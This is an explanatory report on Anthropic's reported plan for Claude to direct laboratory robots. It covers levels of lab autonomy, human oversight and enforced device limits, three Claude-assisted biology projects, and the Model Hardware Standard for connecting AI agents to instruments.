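# Anthropic's plan for Claude to direct robots in its biology laboratory

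## The reported plan and what autonomy means in a laboratory

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a family of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. In 2026 the company set up a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. That September, a news report described the company's aim of having Claude direct robots through scientific experiments with limited human intervention. Robots have handled samples in biology laboratories for decades, but putting a general-purpose language model in charge of them would be newer. The report did not specify how much of an experiment Claude would control.

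### Who said what

Jeffrey Dastin and Michael Erman first reported on the laboratory on 18 September 2026, in Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). The news site Ya Libnan (2026) reprinted the article the next day. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter told the reporters that Anthropic had built a wet lab, which is a laboratory for physical experiments with liquids, cells or molecules. They also said that Anthropic, like other biotech companies, was embracing physical automation.

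Only one of the two people said that Anthropic wants to push Claude's ability to direct "robotic units" in experiments "with limited human intervention". The quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase.

In an interview three days before publication, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed that the lab existed and said that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time. He said Anthropic was at a very early stage of using AI to "automate the execution of lab work", though he thought this could speed up a great many processes. A spokesperson added that Anthropic believes human oversight and involvement are essential for safety.

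The strongest statement about autonomy comes from one anonymous source and concerns something the company wants. It is still worth considering, because Kauderer-Abrams's remark about being in the early innings is consistent with it: the company presumably plans to continue. But the anonymous source gives no date, machine or type of experiment, and doesn't say that the robots would be in the Bay Area lab, although the surrounding paragraphs suggest they would. "Limited" could also mean anything from hardly any human work to a great deal.

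The spokesperson's assurance that human oversight is essential is just as vague. Oversight might mean that a scientist approves each plan, or even each transfer of liquid, before a machine moves. It might also mean that someone watches the run, can halt it, or only checks the data or the log afterwards. "Involvement" is looser still, because a person who only refills the reagents is involved. The assurance also does not establish who has the authority to stop a run.

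On the day of the Reuters story, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) presented the reported wish as a definite plan for a specific site, citing Reuters for the claim that the company "will use robots" to automate certain tasks there. Deutscher also guessed, reasonably, that the lab would use the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's August 2026 specification for letting AI agents operate physical devices. (An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools or equipment.) Five days after the Reuters story, Anthropic stated in a post that human scientists perform all of the lab work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

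### Where the lab came from and what it is for

Reuters reported that Anthropic created the lab "quietly", which is fair, though the company had not hidden it completely. In May 2026, four months before the exclusive, Kauderer-Abrams appeared at a synthetic biology conference in San Jose. The organisers' account of the session, SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), already mentioned that Anthropic had opened wet labs for its own basic research. Anthropic later wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that it formed its life sciences research group in the spring of 2026 and had to build its own lab for the purpose, which agrees with the May date.

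Two other moves from the same months make the lab look like part of an effort to build a drug company. In April Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old startup. Media reports put the price at about $400 million in stock; Anthropic confirmed the purchase to Reuters but would not comment on the price. At an event in San Francisco in June, Kauderer-Abrams announced that Anthropic would start its own drug programmes. They would cover preclinical work, the research that comes before trials in people, in areas that established companies find financially unattractive.

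Neither move has much to do with robots. SynBioBeta described Coefficient's expertise as choosing biological targets, selecting types of drug and planning portfolios, and Anthropic said the startup would help it build tools for drug development. The lab is also less closely tied to the drug programmes than the Reuters headline implies. After the interview with Kauderer-Abrams, a spokesperson clarified that the lab is not for drug discovery specifically, but declined to elaborate. In a post on 23 September, Anthropic said the group focuses on fundamental biology: searching collections of DNA data for unfamiliar families of proteins, generating large numbers of hypotheses, and testing them in the lab.

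The lab may also be meant to produce data for training Claude. At the May conference, Kauderer-Abrams said that biology rarely offers the clean pairs of problem and answer that make it fairly easy to train models in mathematics or programming, and that there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. A company with its own lab can produce some of the missing answers by experiment. Anthropic has not said that it built the lab for this reason, but its post describes a single team whose work runs from training Claude in biology to running experiments.

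Anthropic does some of the experimental work in its own facilities and some with outside partners, an arrangement Kauderer-Abrams called "typical of what you would see in most biotech companies". The company outsources work when that is efficient and keeps what it can do faster itself. Its job advertisements suggest that it was still recruiting for both science and logistics. One was for an expert in characterising proteins and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), and another was for a leader who could expand purchasing and other operations.

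### Machines, agents and loops

Much of the work in a wet lab is moving small volumes of liquid, mixing them, heating or cooling them, and measuring what happens. Scientists call this bench work. A person moves the liquid with a pipette, a handheld tool that draws up and releases a set volume. A liquid handler uses a row of tips on a moving head, and usually dispenses into a plastic plate with dozens or hundreds of small wells. A plate reader then measures light or colour in every well.

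*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026), a review written largely for people who run shared university facilities, puts such stand-alone machines in the simplest class of laboratory automation. They remove manual steps, but people still direct them one experiment at a time. A workcell automates more, with a robot that carries plates between several instruments and scheduling software that times the moves. Drug screening has long used workcells.

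A hypothetical experiment helps show what an AI model could add. A biologist wants to know at what temperature an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, stops working. The biologist heats enzyme samples to eight temperatures, adds a substance that turns yellow when the enzyme acts on it, and measures the colour.

Under scripted automation, someone writes out every step in advance, including how much liquid to move, which wells to move it between, and how long to wait. The liquid handler can repeat that sequence any number of times. If the enzyme survives all eight temperatures, the machine will still run the same uninformative plate again unless someone rewrites the script.

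With an agent, the biologist states the aim, and the model works out the commands, sends them to the machines, checks what happened and adjusts. Ginkgo Bioworks, a laboratory automation company with an obvious interest in the matter, contrasts this with scripted automation in *What is an autonomous lab?*. A scripted system needs orders such as "move this pipette tip from A1 to B3", whereas an autonomous one should accept "measure how this enzyme behaves across these conditions". An agent may still do all this and then hand over the results and wait for further instructions.

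In a closed loop, software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next without waiting for a person to decide. If the results showed that the enzyme's activity vanishes somewhere between 60 and 70 degrees, the software would have the machines run a second plate with finer steps in that range. A laboratory where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out in this way is called a self-driving laboratory.

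Closed loops are older than language models. A "robot scientist" named Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them on its own equipment. Fox and Martens recount that its designers described the loop in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009. Ordinary statistics can pick the next experiment well when the choice is narrow. An agent can also operate a liquid handler without closing any loop, if a scientist picks every experiment.

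That makes it risky to arrange these systems on one line from less to more autonomous, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) does. The paper distinguishes robotic laboratories, which carry out fixed operations, from self-driving laboratories, which use results to select later experiments, and agentic systems, which turn goals into plans and tool calls. It adds "dark laboratories", which aim to keep running through faults, and describes all four as a spectrum. The definitions are useful, but a single spectrum makes it hard to see how freely the features combine.

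The wording in Reuters fits an agent that directs machines and includes nothing about a closed loop. On a separate page about its science research, Anthropic describes discovery as a cycle of designing and conducting an experiment, interpreting the results and revising the question, and says it wants to "tighten these loops". The methods it lists include tools that make researchers more efficient, so researchers remain part of the cycle.

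### Seven tasks in an experiment

"Carrying out an experiment" covers seven tasks: choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the protocol, doing the bench work, handling faults, interpreting the results, and deciding what comes next. Who does each task and who may stop it are separate questions.

Choosing the question comes first. Someone decides that the enzyme's heat tolerance is worth a week's work, and whoever controls the budget or the building can refuse. This is the last task that people hand over. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts AI research systems into six levels by how much people intervene. In its scheme, a Level 4 system can pose subsidiary questions within a broad field that people have defined. Only a system at Level 5, the top level, can identify important problems for itself.

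Designing the experiment means choosing the temperatures, the number of repeats and the controls, such as a well with no enzyme. Writing the protocol means turning that design into exact volumes, times and an order of steps, all of which a machine needs as code. The two tasks require different knowledge, and a sound design fails if the protocol specifies a volume too small for the pipette to measure.

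Language models are clearly useful for both, since the product is text and a person can easily stop a mistake by reading the plan before it is carried out. But *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) puts a system that only proposes procedures, while a human selects and executes every action, on the lowest of five levels of autonomy. To rank higher, a system has to demonstrate that it has authority to act, uses feedback, recovers from failure, and operates within constraints.

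People or machines can do the bench work. Even when machines do it, someone usually still has to thaw the enzyme, load the tips, fill the reservoirs and empty the waste. A person in the room can stop the machines by pressing an emergency stop, but a person following the run from home depends on the software to pass the command along.

How faults are handled determines how much human labour an automated run saves. Fox and Martens write that autonomous platforms can be brittle when clogs, contamination or precipitates (solids that form in a liquid) occur, all of which experienced technicians deal with routinely. Someone has to notice the fault, fix it, and judge whether the data from that run are still usable. If the machine halts at every error, people still have to do this work, and whether the run needs only "limited human intervention" depends on how often faults occur.

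To interpret the results, software can easily subtract the background, fit a curve and report that the enzyme loses half its activity at 64 degrees. It is harder to judge whether that number describes the enzyme or a bad batch of it. This judgement matters more in a closed loop, where one false observation can distort the decisions that follow, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* warns. By the time a person checks the data at the end of the week and finds the error, the system will have run several days of experiments based on it.

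Decisions about what to do next range from small ones, such as which plate to run next in a series, to large ones, such as whether to drop the enzyme and study another. A laboratory can easily give the small decisions to software and keep the large ones for its scientists. In that case, a cap on the number of runs may be the laboratory's most important mechanism for stopping the work.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chemistry experiment that used an agent attached to an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies their molecules by mass. The aim was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, worked best in a reaction. The agent ordered the measurements, interpreted them, flagged samples that had failed to transfer, and named the best oxidant and amount. An independent analysis of the same signals gave the same ranking. In the terms used above, the agent interpreted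 results, decided on the next measurement and did part of the fault handling.

But the agent had no direct access to the instrument. Laboratory software validated and logged each request, a researcher had to approve the campaign and switch it on before anything ran, and the agent could not change the limits the researcher had set. People did little of the interpreting, but they decided what could run. "Human oversight" there means approval in advance plus enforced limits, which is much more specific than the statement from Anthropic's spokesperson.

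Rating autonomy by task also tends to give a more accurate picture than one grade for a whole organisation. The evidence comes from AI development, but the pattern probably carries over to biology. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a new AI model, nine of the project's core contributors rated how independently AI had worked in 11 kinds of task. On a five-level scale, they put experimentation and monitoring at Level 4, along with deployment engineering, but put the design of the model's architecture and of its learning algorithms at only Level 2. The team was rating its own workflow, so the exact levels deserve little weight. The unevenness between tasks is more believable, and an average would have hidden it.

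### A published scale of autonomy

Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted for biology the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. In their version, the scientist is the driver and the laboratory equipment is the car. They define automation as any machine taking over actions from a human, and autonomy as automation that keeps working, resiliently and independently, in a complex and open environment. By these definitions, a liquid handler that repeats a script flawlessly for ten years is automated but has little autonomy.

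Beal and Rogers do not divide an experiment into the same seven tasks, so the match in the table is approximate.

| Level | What the machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Essentially nothing | All seven tasks |
| 1: Investigator assistance | Narrow, labour-intensive pieces of bench work or analysis | Everything else, including careful set-up for each run |
| 2: Partial autonomy | Also fill in details of a protocol, or check their own operation against a list of likely problems | Choose the question, settle the main design, interpret the results, decide what comes next |
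| 3: Conditional autonomy | Run several cycles of design, bench work and testing, with some routine interpretation | Choose the question, deal with anomalies, review each finished batch |
| 4: Highly autonomous investigation | Carry out all protocols and the routine data analysis | Choose the question, judge results against the goal, adjust the plan |
| 5: Machine investigator | Everything between the goal and the result | Set goals and receive results |

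The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2, a laboratory can buy separate clever devices and let people carry information between them. At Level 3, the parts, each at Level 2 or better, have to work together and adapt to one another's results. Under Beal and Rogers's minimum test, the system should not propose a piece of DNA again if it has failed during building or testing.

They also point to two tasks that descriptions of automated research often omit. Configuration connects one stage's output to the next stage's input. Curation supplies machine-readable information, such as protocols and an inventory of equipment, strains and reagents. A fair amount of a robot's apparent independence comes from work that people did beforehand. In 2020 curation was slow, mostly manual and dependent on rare expertise, and an expert often needed several attempts to write a new protocol script.

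The scale is unclear about the last of the seven tasks. At Level 3 the machine already goes from one cycle to the next without a person, but at Level 4 a human still has to adjust the plan. The two levels are consistent only if small decisions about the next run are different from large decisions about direction, and the level numbers do not separate them. Beal and Rogers also say little about who may stop the work. At Level 3 the system calls people in when something anomalous happens, so the machine decides when a human should look.

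Other scales use the same numbers for different things, so "Level 3 laboratory" means very little without the name of the scale. Fox and Martens define Level 3 as a laboratory that users operate remotely through software while humans still direct the experimental strategy. The loop closes at their Level 4, with human oversight of goals and safety. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* also closes the loop at its fourth level, but at its third, machine-generated procedures control the equipment while a person authorises key steps or handles exceptions.

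A high autonomy level does not mean that a system works well, either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that autonomy must be reported separately from capability, reliability and risk, and Fox and Martens note that a well-run Level 2 workcell may be more valuable to a shared facility than a fragile Level 4 prototype. Hung, Yager and colleagues surveyed researchers about automation in materials science and found, among 102 responses, cases where people preferred partial automation to a fully self-driving laboratory.

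In 2020, Beal and Rogers judged that Adam and its successor Eve, which searched for drugs, had arguably reached Level 4, but that nearly all other work in the field was still minimally automated, with fragments at Level 2 at best. They compared the Level 4 demonstrations to self-driving cars on a closed test course, because they were narrow in scope, fragile, and dependent on a lot of preparation. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review that adapts their levels, describes a shift during the 2020s from Levels 1 and 2 towards Levels 3 and 4.

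That review also defines Level 3 in words very close to those in the Reuters story, as systems that run several cycles under predefined conditions "with limited human intervention". The similar wording doesn't show that Anthropic is aiming for Level 3, because Fox and Martens apply the same phrase to automated biomedical laboratories in general, a category that for them starts with the stand-alone liquid handler.

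The verbs in the two statements are more informative. The anonymous source spoke of directing robots to carry out experiments, and Kauderer-Abrams of automating the execution of lab work. Both descriptions cover the protocol, the bench work and perhaps the handling of faults. Claude would fit both if it turned a scientist's plan into machine commands, checked them for likely problems and reported back, which is roughly Level 2 on Beal and Rogers's scale. For Level 3, it would also have to use the results to design and start the next cycle without asking anyone, and neither statement describes that.

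## Who does the work in Anthropic's laboratory now

Anthropic wrote in its post of 23 September 2026 that human scientists do all of the work in its laboratory. The same month, the technology news site TechCrunch quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude may one day run lab equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today".

Amodei's remark is more informative than the post because he specifically ruled out Claude operating the machines. A scientist who loads a liquid handler and starts a script is still doing the lab work in the ordinary sense, so the sentence in the post leaves room for scripted automation. That would fit what two people told Reuters, that Anthropic was embracing physical automation. Both statements come from the company, but it has commercial reasons to promote what Claude can do, so its statements that Claude isn't doing something yet are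 fairly believable.

Anthropic's recruiting also fits a lab where people do the experiments by hand. SynBioBeta reported in May 2026 that the company was hiring biologists, and Anthropic has advertised for a protein and nucleic acid expert, a job that usually involves bench work. But a company can hire biologists and automation engineers at the same time.

Claude does much of the computer work, and its share varies by project. Anthropic has described three projects in enough detail to show who did what: a search for unknown enzymes, a study of protein design, and an investigation of hollow particles called vaults. Outside companies did the bench work for the protein designs.

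### The enzyme search

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biologists use them to study RNA and edit genomes. Anthropic's scientists wanted to find new ones and the genes that work alongside them.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report on the project by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why they thought a language model could help. Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, many from DNA collected in the environment. Biologists usually search them with software that finds relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses any oddity outside those features. An expert might spot the oddity, but there are far too many sequences for experts to examine.

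In a single research brief, the scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

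The result that made the news came from an agent's detour. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The DNA belonged to jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but it lacks the other genes that normally accompany CRISPR repeats. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

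People took a larger part in the second phase, after the reports arrived. Yoon and colleagues write that they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's scientists also tested the array in the lab and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. These RNAs also appear in published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A quarter of an hour into the infection, they accounted for up to 8% of the RNA that came from the phage. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs, and nobody yet knows what ART does.

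The seven tasks from the previous section describe a physical experiment, so they fit a database search only loosely. With that allowance, the project divides like this:

| Step | Who did it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Picking reverse transcriptases and writing the brief | Anthropic's scientists | Choosing the question |
| Planning searches and opening new ones | Claude | Designing the experiment |
| Turning the plans into code | Claude | Writing the protocol |
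| Reviewing each task during the run | Claude | Handling faults |
| Scoring the candidates and writing 19 reports | Claude | Interpreting the results |
| Reading the reports and following up ART | Anthropic's scientists | Deciding what comes next |
| Analysing ART further | Scientists directed, Claude wrote and ran the code | Interpreting the results |
| Testing the array in the lab | Anthropic's scientists | Bench work |

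Claude had the most freedom between the brief and the reports. The agents chose their own smaller questions within a field that people had chosen, which is roughly Level 4 in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. But they worked entirely on a computer, where a mistake wastes only computing time.

People oversaw the search by reading the reports after it had ended. The agents processed 215.6 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), more than anyone could have read as they appeared. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a database search, because people can throw away a bad report without harming the database. It would be a weaker safeguard for a liquid handler, which could use up a week's supply of enzyme before anyone opened the first report.

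### How much people guided the search

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role don't quite agree. In the post, Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and that the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the lab work. Yoon and colleagues say they also directed the later analysis. The accounts are compatible if the post refers only to Claude's discovery of ART. For the project as a whole, the technical report is the better guide because it separates the discovery from the later analysis.

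TechCrunch quoted Amodei as saying that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, likewise wrote that the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. Anthropic edited its post on 7 October, after scientists began to dispute the claim, but kept the phrase about high-level direction.

The main challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reported that Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings. The team had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this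 information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If that is right, it resolves the concern about training. It doesn't address the possibility that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, which Mestre considered more likely, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying.

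The brief is the obvious place for such guidance. Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as a test case. They add that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and an RNA encoded nearby. A scientist who knows this can narrow the search a lot before the first agent starts. Some specialists apparently knew more. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's scientists may have heard something about them too, though there is no evidence that they had.

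Anthropic's evidence is the record of the agents' sessions. According to Yoon and colleagues, the transcripts show that Claude identified ART by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude noticed the repeats for itself during the run, but it can't establish what the scientists knew when they wrote the brief, because the sessions began afterwards.

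So people chose where to look, and Claude probably found ART there without being led to it. The dispute could change how much credit Claude deserves for the search, but on either account people did the bench work.

### Protein designs that other companies made

A month before the enzyme post, Anthropic published a study with a clearer division between computer work and laboratory work. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed minibinders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, so finding something that binds is a common early step in drug development.

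Anthropic's staff chose the targets, most of which other groups had already used as benchmarks, and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. They gave Claude access to the internet, papers on protein design, and powerful processors for running specialist design software. Claude had 48 hours to work on all the targets at once in one version of the test, and Mythos Preview had 24 hours for each target in the other.

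Claude picked a site on each target, generated structures that might fit it, and improved them over several rounds of simulation. It then screened the candidates for proteins that cells could produce and that would stay dissolved and bind to the target. It chose 30 designs per target in each version of the test.

People gave no scientific or technical advice during the runs. They only approved some of Claude's requests, such as those for network access or permission to run code, and fixed problems with the computing infrastructure. But the prompt was long enough to hold a lot of expert advice, so Beal and Rogers's point about preparatory work applies here too.

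A person then ordered the designs, and two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Claude had a connection to Gmail during the design sessions and might have been able to order by email, but Anthropic lists ordering among the tasks that people did. The approvals during the run governed what Claude could do on a computer, and a person made the decision to have the proteins physically produced when placing the order.

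Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. When the models worked on all the targets at once, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% did. Anthropic says the usual rate is 10% to 15%. The results leave out a sixteenth target because its measurements were inconclusive, as the protein clumped and stuck to other things.

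These are strong results for design, but they also show why the bench work mattered. Almost three-quarters of the candidates failed to bind, even though Claude had screened them in simulation before submitting them. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which comes from bacteria, was confirmed to bind. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, produced no binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, while Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

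Anthropic does not specify which steps machines carried out at Adaptyv or Twist, or who controlled the machines. Claude produced a list of protein sequences, and people sent them to a supplier, as they could have done with a human designer's sequences. The study is therefore not an example of Claude running a robotic laboratory, even if Adaptyv's process was highly automated.

Claude used the results of one round of simulation to choose the next, but it could not do the same with results from wet-lab tests. Those tests take weeks and the design sessions lasted a day or two, so the measurements arrived too late to affect the designs.

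The second experiment in the same post began with existing laboratory measurements, the stage at which the first one ended. A contract laboratory had examined a compound using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a series of peaks that show how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged, and liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a sample into its components and measures their mass. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files and a short prompt.

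Claude returned the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also noticed four broad NMR peaks that probably came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. To check, it proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had independently run the same check three days after the first measurement. When Claude received that file, it first concluded that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

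Here Claude interpreted results and proposed a sensible next measurement, two of the tasks a closed loop needs, but it had no means of running the measurement. The Model Hardware Standard could in principle provide one. Still, this was one routine sample, and a chemist would have known the heavy-water check as standard practice. Choosing that check is much easier than deciding what to do after a strange result.

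Anthropic has since continued to use outside laboratories, on a larger scale. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling*, published on 17 September 2026, announced a protein design competition with Adaptyv that includes wet-lab testing for more than 5,000 designs. In October, Anthropic described another task, in which an internal research version of Claude designed minibinders against scorpion nerve toxins.

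The August post also sets out a larger ambition, for Claude to run the "entire development process end-to-end" for every type of drug. Anthropic uses "end-to-end" in the same post for the minibinder campaigns, in which people placed the orders and other companies made the proteins, so the phrase evidently doesn't have to include lab work or imply a plan for robots.

### The vault particles

In its September post, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to establish a way of doing biology in which agents collaborate with humans "in every step of the process". The lab's work on vaults, published on 4 November, comes closer to that description than the enzyme search does.

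Vaults are large hollow particles made mostly of many copies of one protein. Researchers first isolated them from rat liver in 1986, and a typical human cell probably contains about 10,000, but their function is still unknown. Bacteria and phages have related proteins. In *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues investigated whether those proteins also assemble into vaults, since a simpler relative might offer clues to what human vaults do.

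Eight of the proteins formed vaults when the team produced them in the bacterium *E. coli*. The one they studied most closely, L05, comes from a phage. Its shell has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and encloses about 25% more space. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presents L05's structure as the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from prokaryotes, the group of simple organisms that includes bacteria.

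The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) that Claude searched a database of about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein, which turned up in fewer than 1% of the species with sequenced genomes. The researchers selected 44 candidates, and Claude helped design the pieces of DNA that would make bacteria produce them. Of the seven tasks, Claude helped with designing the experiment, and people made the initial decision to study vaults.

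Claude also helped change the protocol. Purifying vaults usually takes about three days. The team used size-exclusion chromatography, in which a liquid flows through a column packed with porous beads. Small molecules enter the pores and move through the column more slowly, while very large particles such as vaults pass around the beads and come out early. Claude suggested loading the contents of the broken cells straight onto the column. With the new procedure, the work from processing the cells to preparing a microscope sample took about 90 minutes.

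That large saving in bench time required no robot. Claude improved the instructions, so people had less to do. Faster experiments at Anthropic therefore aren't good evidence that machines have taken over the work, even if Claude deserves much of the credit.

The last stage was to work out the particle's shape by cryo-electron microscopy. In this method, scientists freeze a sample in a thin layer of ice, take many images of the particles in it, and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. Several Claude agents processed the images with the open-source program RELION. 凤凰网 reported that researchers guided the agents, which reached a first complete model in 34 hours. The final map took about a week.

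Claude needed people to grow the bacteria, purify the particles and collect the images, and they relied on Claude for much of the searching and data processing. Results from the bench could influence what Claude did next, but people had to give Claude those results. People also guided Claude during the work, supervising it more closely than in the enzyme search, where the agents ran for most of a day before anyone read a report.

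In the reported vault work, Claude came closest to operating equipment when it ran RELION, a program that analyses images after a microscope has recorded them. Even a serious mistake in that analysis would not affect the frozen sample, so the researchers could repeat it. The other contributions that 凤凰网 described were searches, designs or advice, and none involved Claude sending a command to a pump, a robot or a microscope.

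The vault project took less than four months, and Anthropic published it about six weeks after the enzyme post. Amodei's remark in September therefore doesn't rule out a change in who did the laboratory work in the final weeks. However, the contributions credited to Claude show no sign of such a change, and Anthropic would have had good reason to announce it.

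## How an AI model operates laboratory equipment

A language model such as Claude produces text, so other software has to convert its output into signals that an instrument accepts, then return the instrument's measurements in a form Claude can read. Many developers already do this for single devices. Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026, about three weeks before the Reuters story. It wants the standard to make the connection work the same way for every device. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia.

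### Incompatible instruments

Laboratories buy instruments from different makers, and each maker supplies its own control software. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the technology company noze, describes a setup at Carnegie Mellon University that ran from three separate computers. The robotic arm received commands from a scheduling program that checked a folder for new job files. The liquid handler accepted commands only through a Windows scripting system. The plate reader had no programming interface through which other software could send it commands, so a person had to click through menus on a screen.

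Engineers usually write custom software for each connection between laboratory devices. Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, said that even a camera and a microscope stage need a custom integration to work together, and that a complicated experiment takes weeks of this work (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*).

The number of possible connections between devices grows quickly, from three for three devices to 21 for seven. Not every pair has to exchange data, so 21 is the worst case, but seven is a realistic number of components. One microscope at Janelia depended on seven programs from different vendors, which someone had to start in a fixed order. With a common interface, each device connects once, so seven devices need seven connections.

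Even an agent with a good plan can't coordinate a liquid handler and a plate reader until somebody has integrated them. Anthropic says that integration typically takes weeks or months and that MHS cuts it to hours or minutes.

### From a request to a movement

MHS gives each device a driver, which is software that translates general commands into ones that device understands, much as a printer driver lets the same word processor print on different printers. MHS drivers have two basic commands. "Read" gets a value, such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one, such as the target temperature.

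To heat an incubator to 37 degrees, for example, Claude writes a short, structured request. The program that runs Claude, called a harness, extracts the request from Claude's output and sends it to the incubator's driver. The driver translates it into the manufacturer's command, and the incubator's electronics switch on the heater. If Claude later requests a temperature reading, that request follows the same path, and the harness adds the resulting number to the text that Claude sees.

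Two commands are enough for a robotic arm as well as a thermostat, probably because MHS treats a machine as a list of values. Writing a new target position makes the arm move, and reading the position shows whether it arrived.

According to noze, the standard, MHS, started from Bast's idea of a shared dictionary, a single table in the computer's memory that holds the current state of every instrument and can be read by any connected program. With this table, adding a camera to the Janelia microscope takes minutes instead of days. Devices can also respond to one another through the table without waiting for Claude, which is presumably what Bast meant by saying they communicate "at bare-metal speed".

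An agent also needs a way to find the available devices. MHS makes each one discoverable over the network in a standard format, but Anthropic has not published the details. Strands Robots, a software library through which Amazon Web Services is supporting MHS, shows one way discovery can work. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that networking is off until a developer turns it on for a particular robot. The robot then broadcasts its presence and keeps sending signals that it is still there. An agent that joins late can see which devices are present and what they are doing, without a central list. In a test version, developers can choose MHS as one of several networks for this.

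Discovery lets scientists write protocols without specifying the make of a machine. On the automation platform of Tetsuwan Scientific, another early tester, a protocol can contain the instruction "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes". The platform then searches the network for a suitable centrifuge and converts the speed into that machine's settings.

### Descriptions and enforced limits

Using a machine well takes more than a list of commands. A paper manual may give the weight of a robotic arm, and only one technician may know that the arm drifts slightly when it is cold. MHS drivers can store such knowledge in plain-language notes called tags. Users write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about the equipment.

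The driver produces a reference file from the tags. It lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic says the file gives the agent everything it needs to operate the device. That seems optimistic, because the file depends on what people remembered to include. If nobody mentions that the arm can reach an expensive microscope lens, the driver may have no limit to protect the lens.

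TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a heavy robotic arm whose vendor can limit the speeds and angles at which an AI may move it. A model could overlook that limit in a manual. Software that enforces the limit checks each command the model sends and blocks any that violate it.

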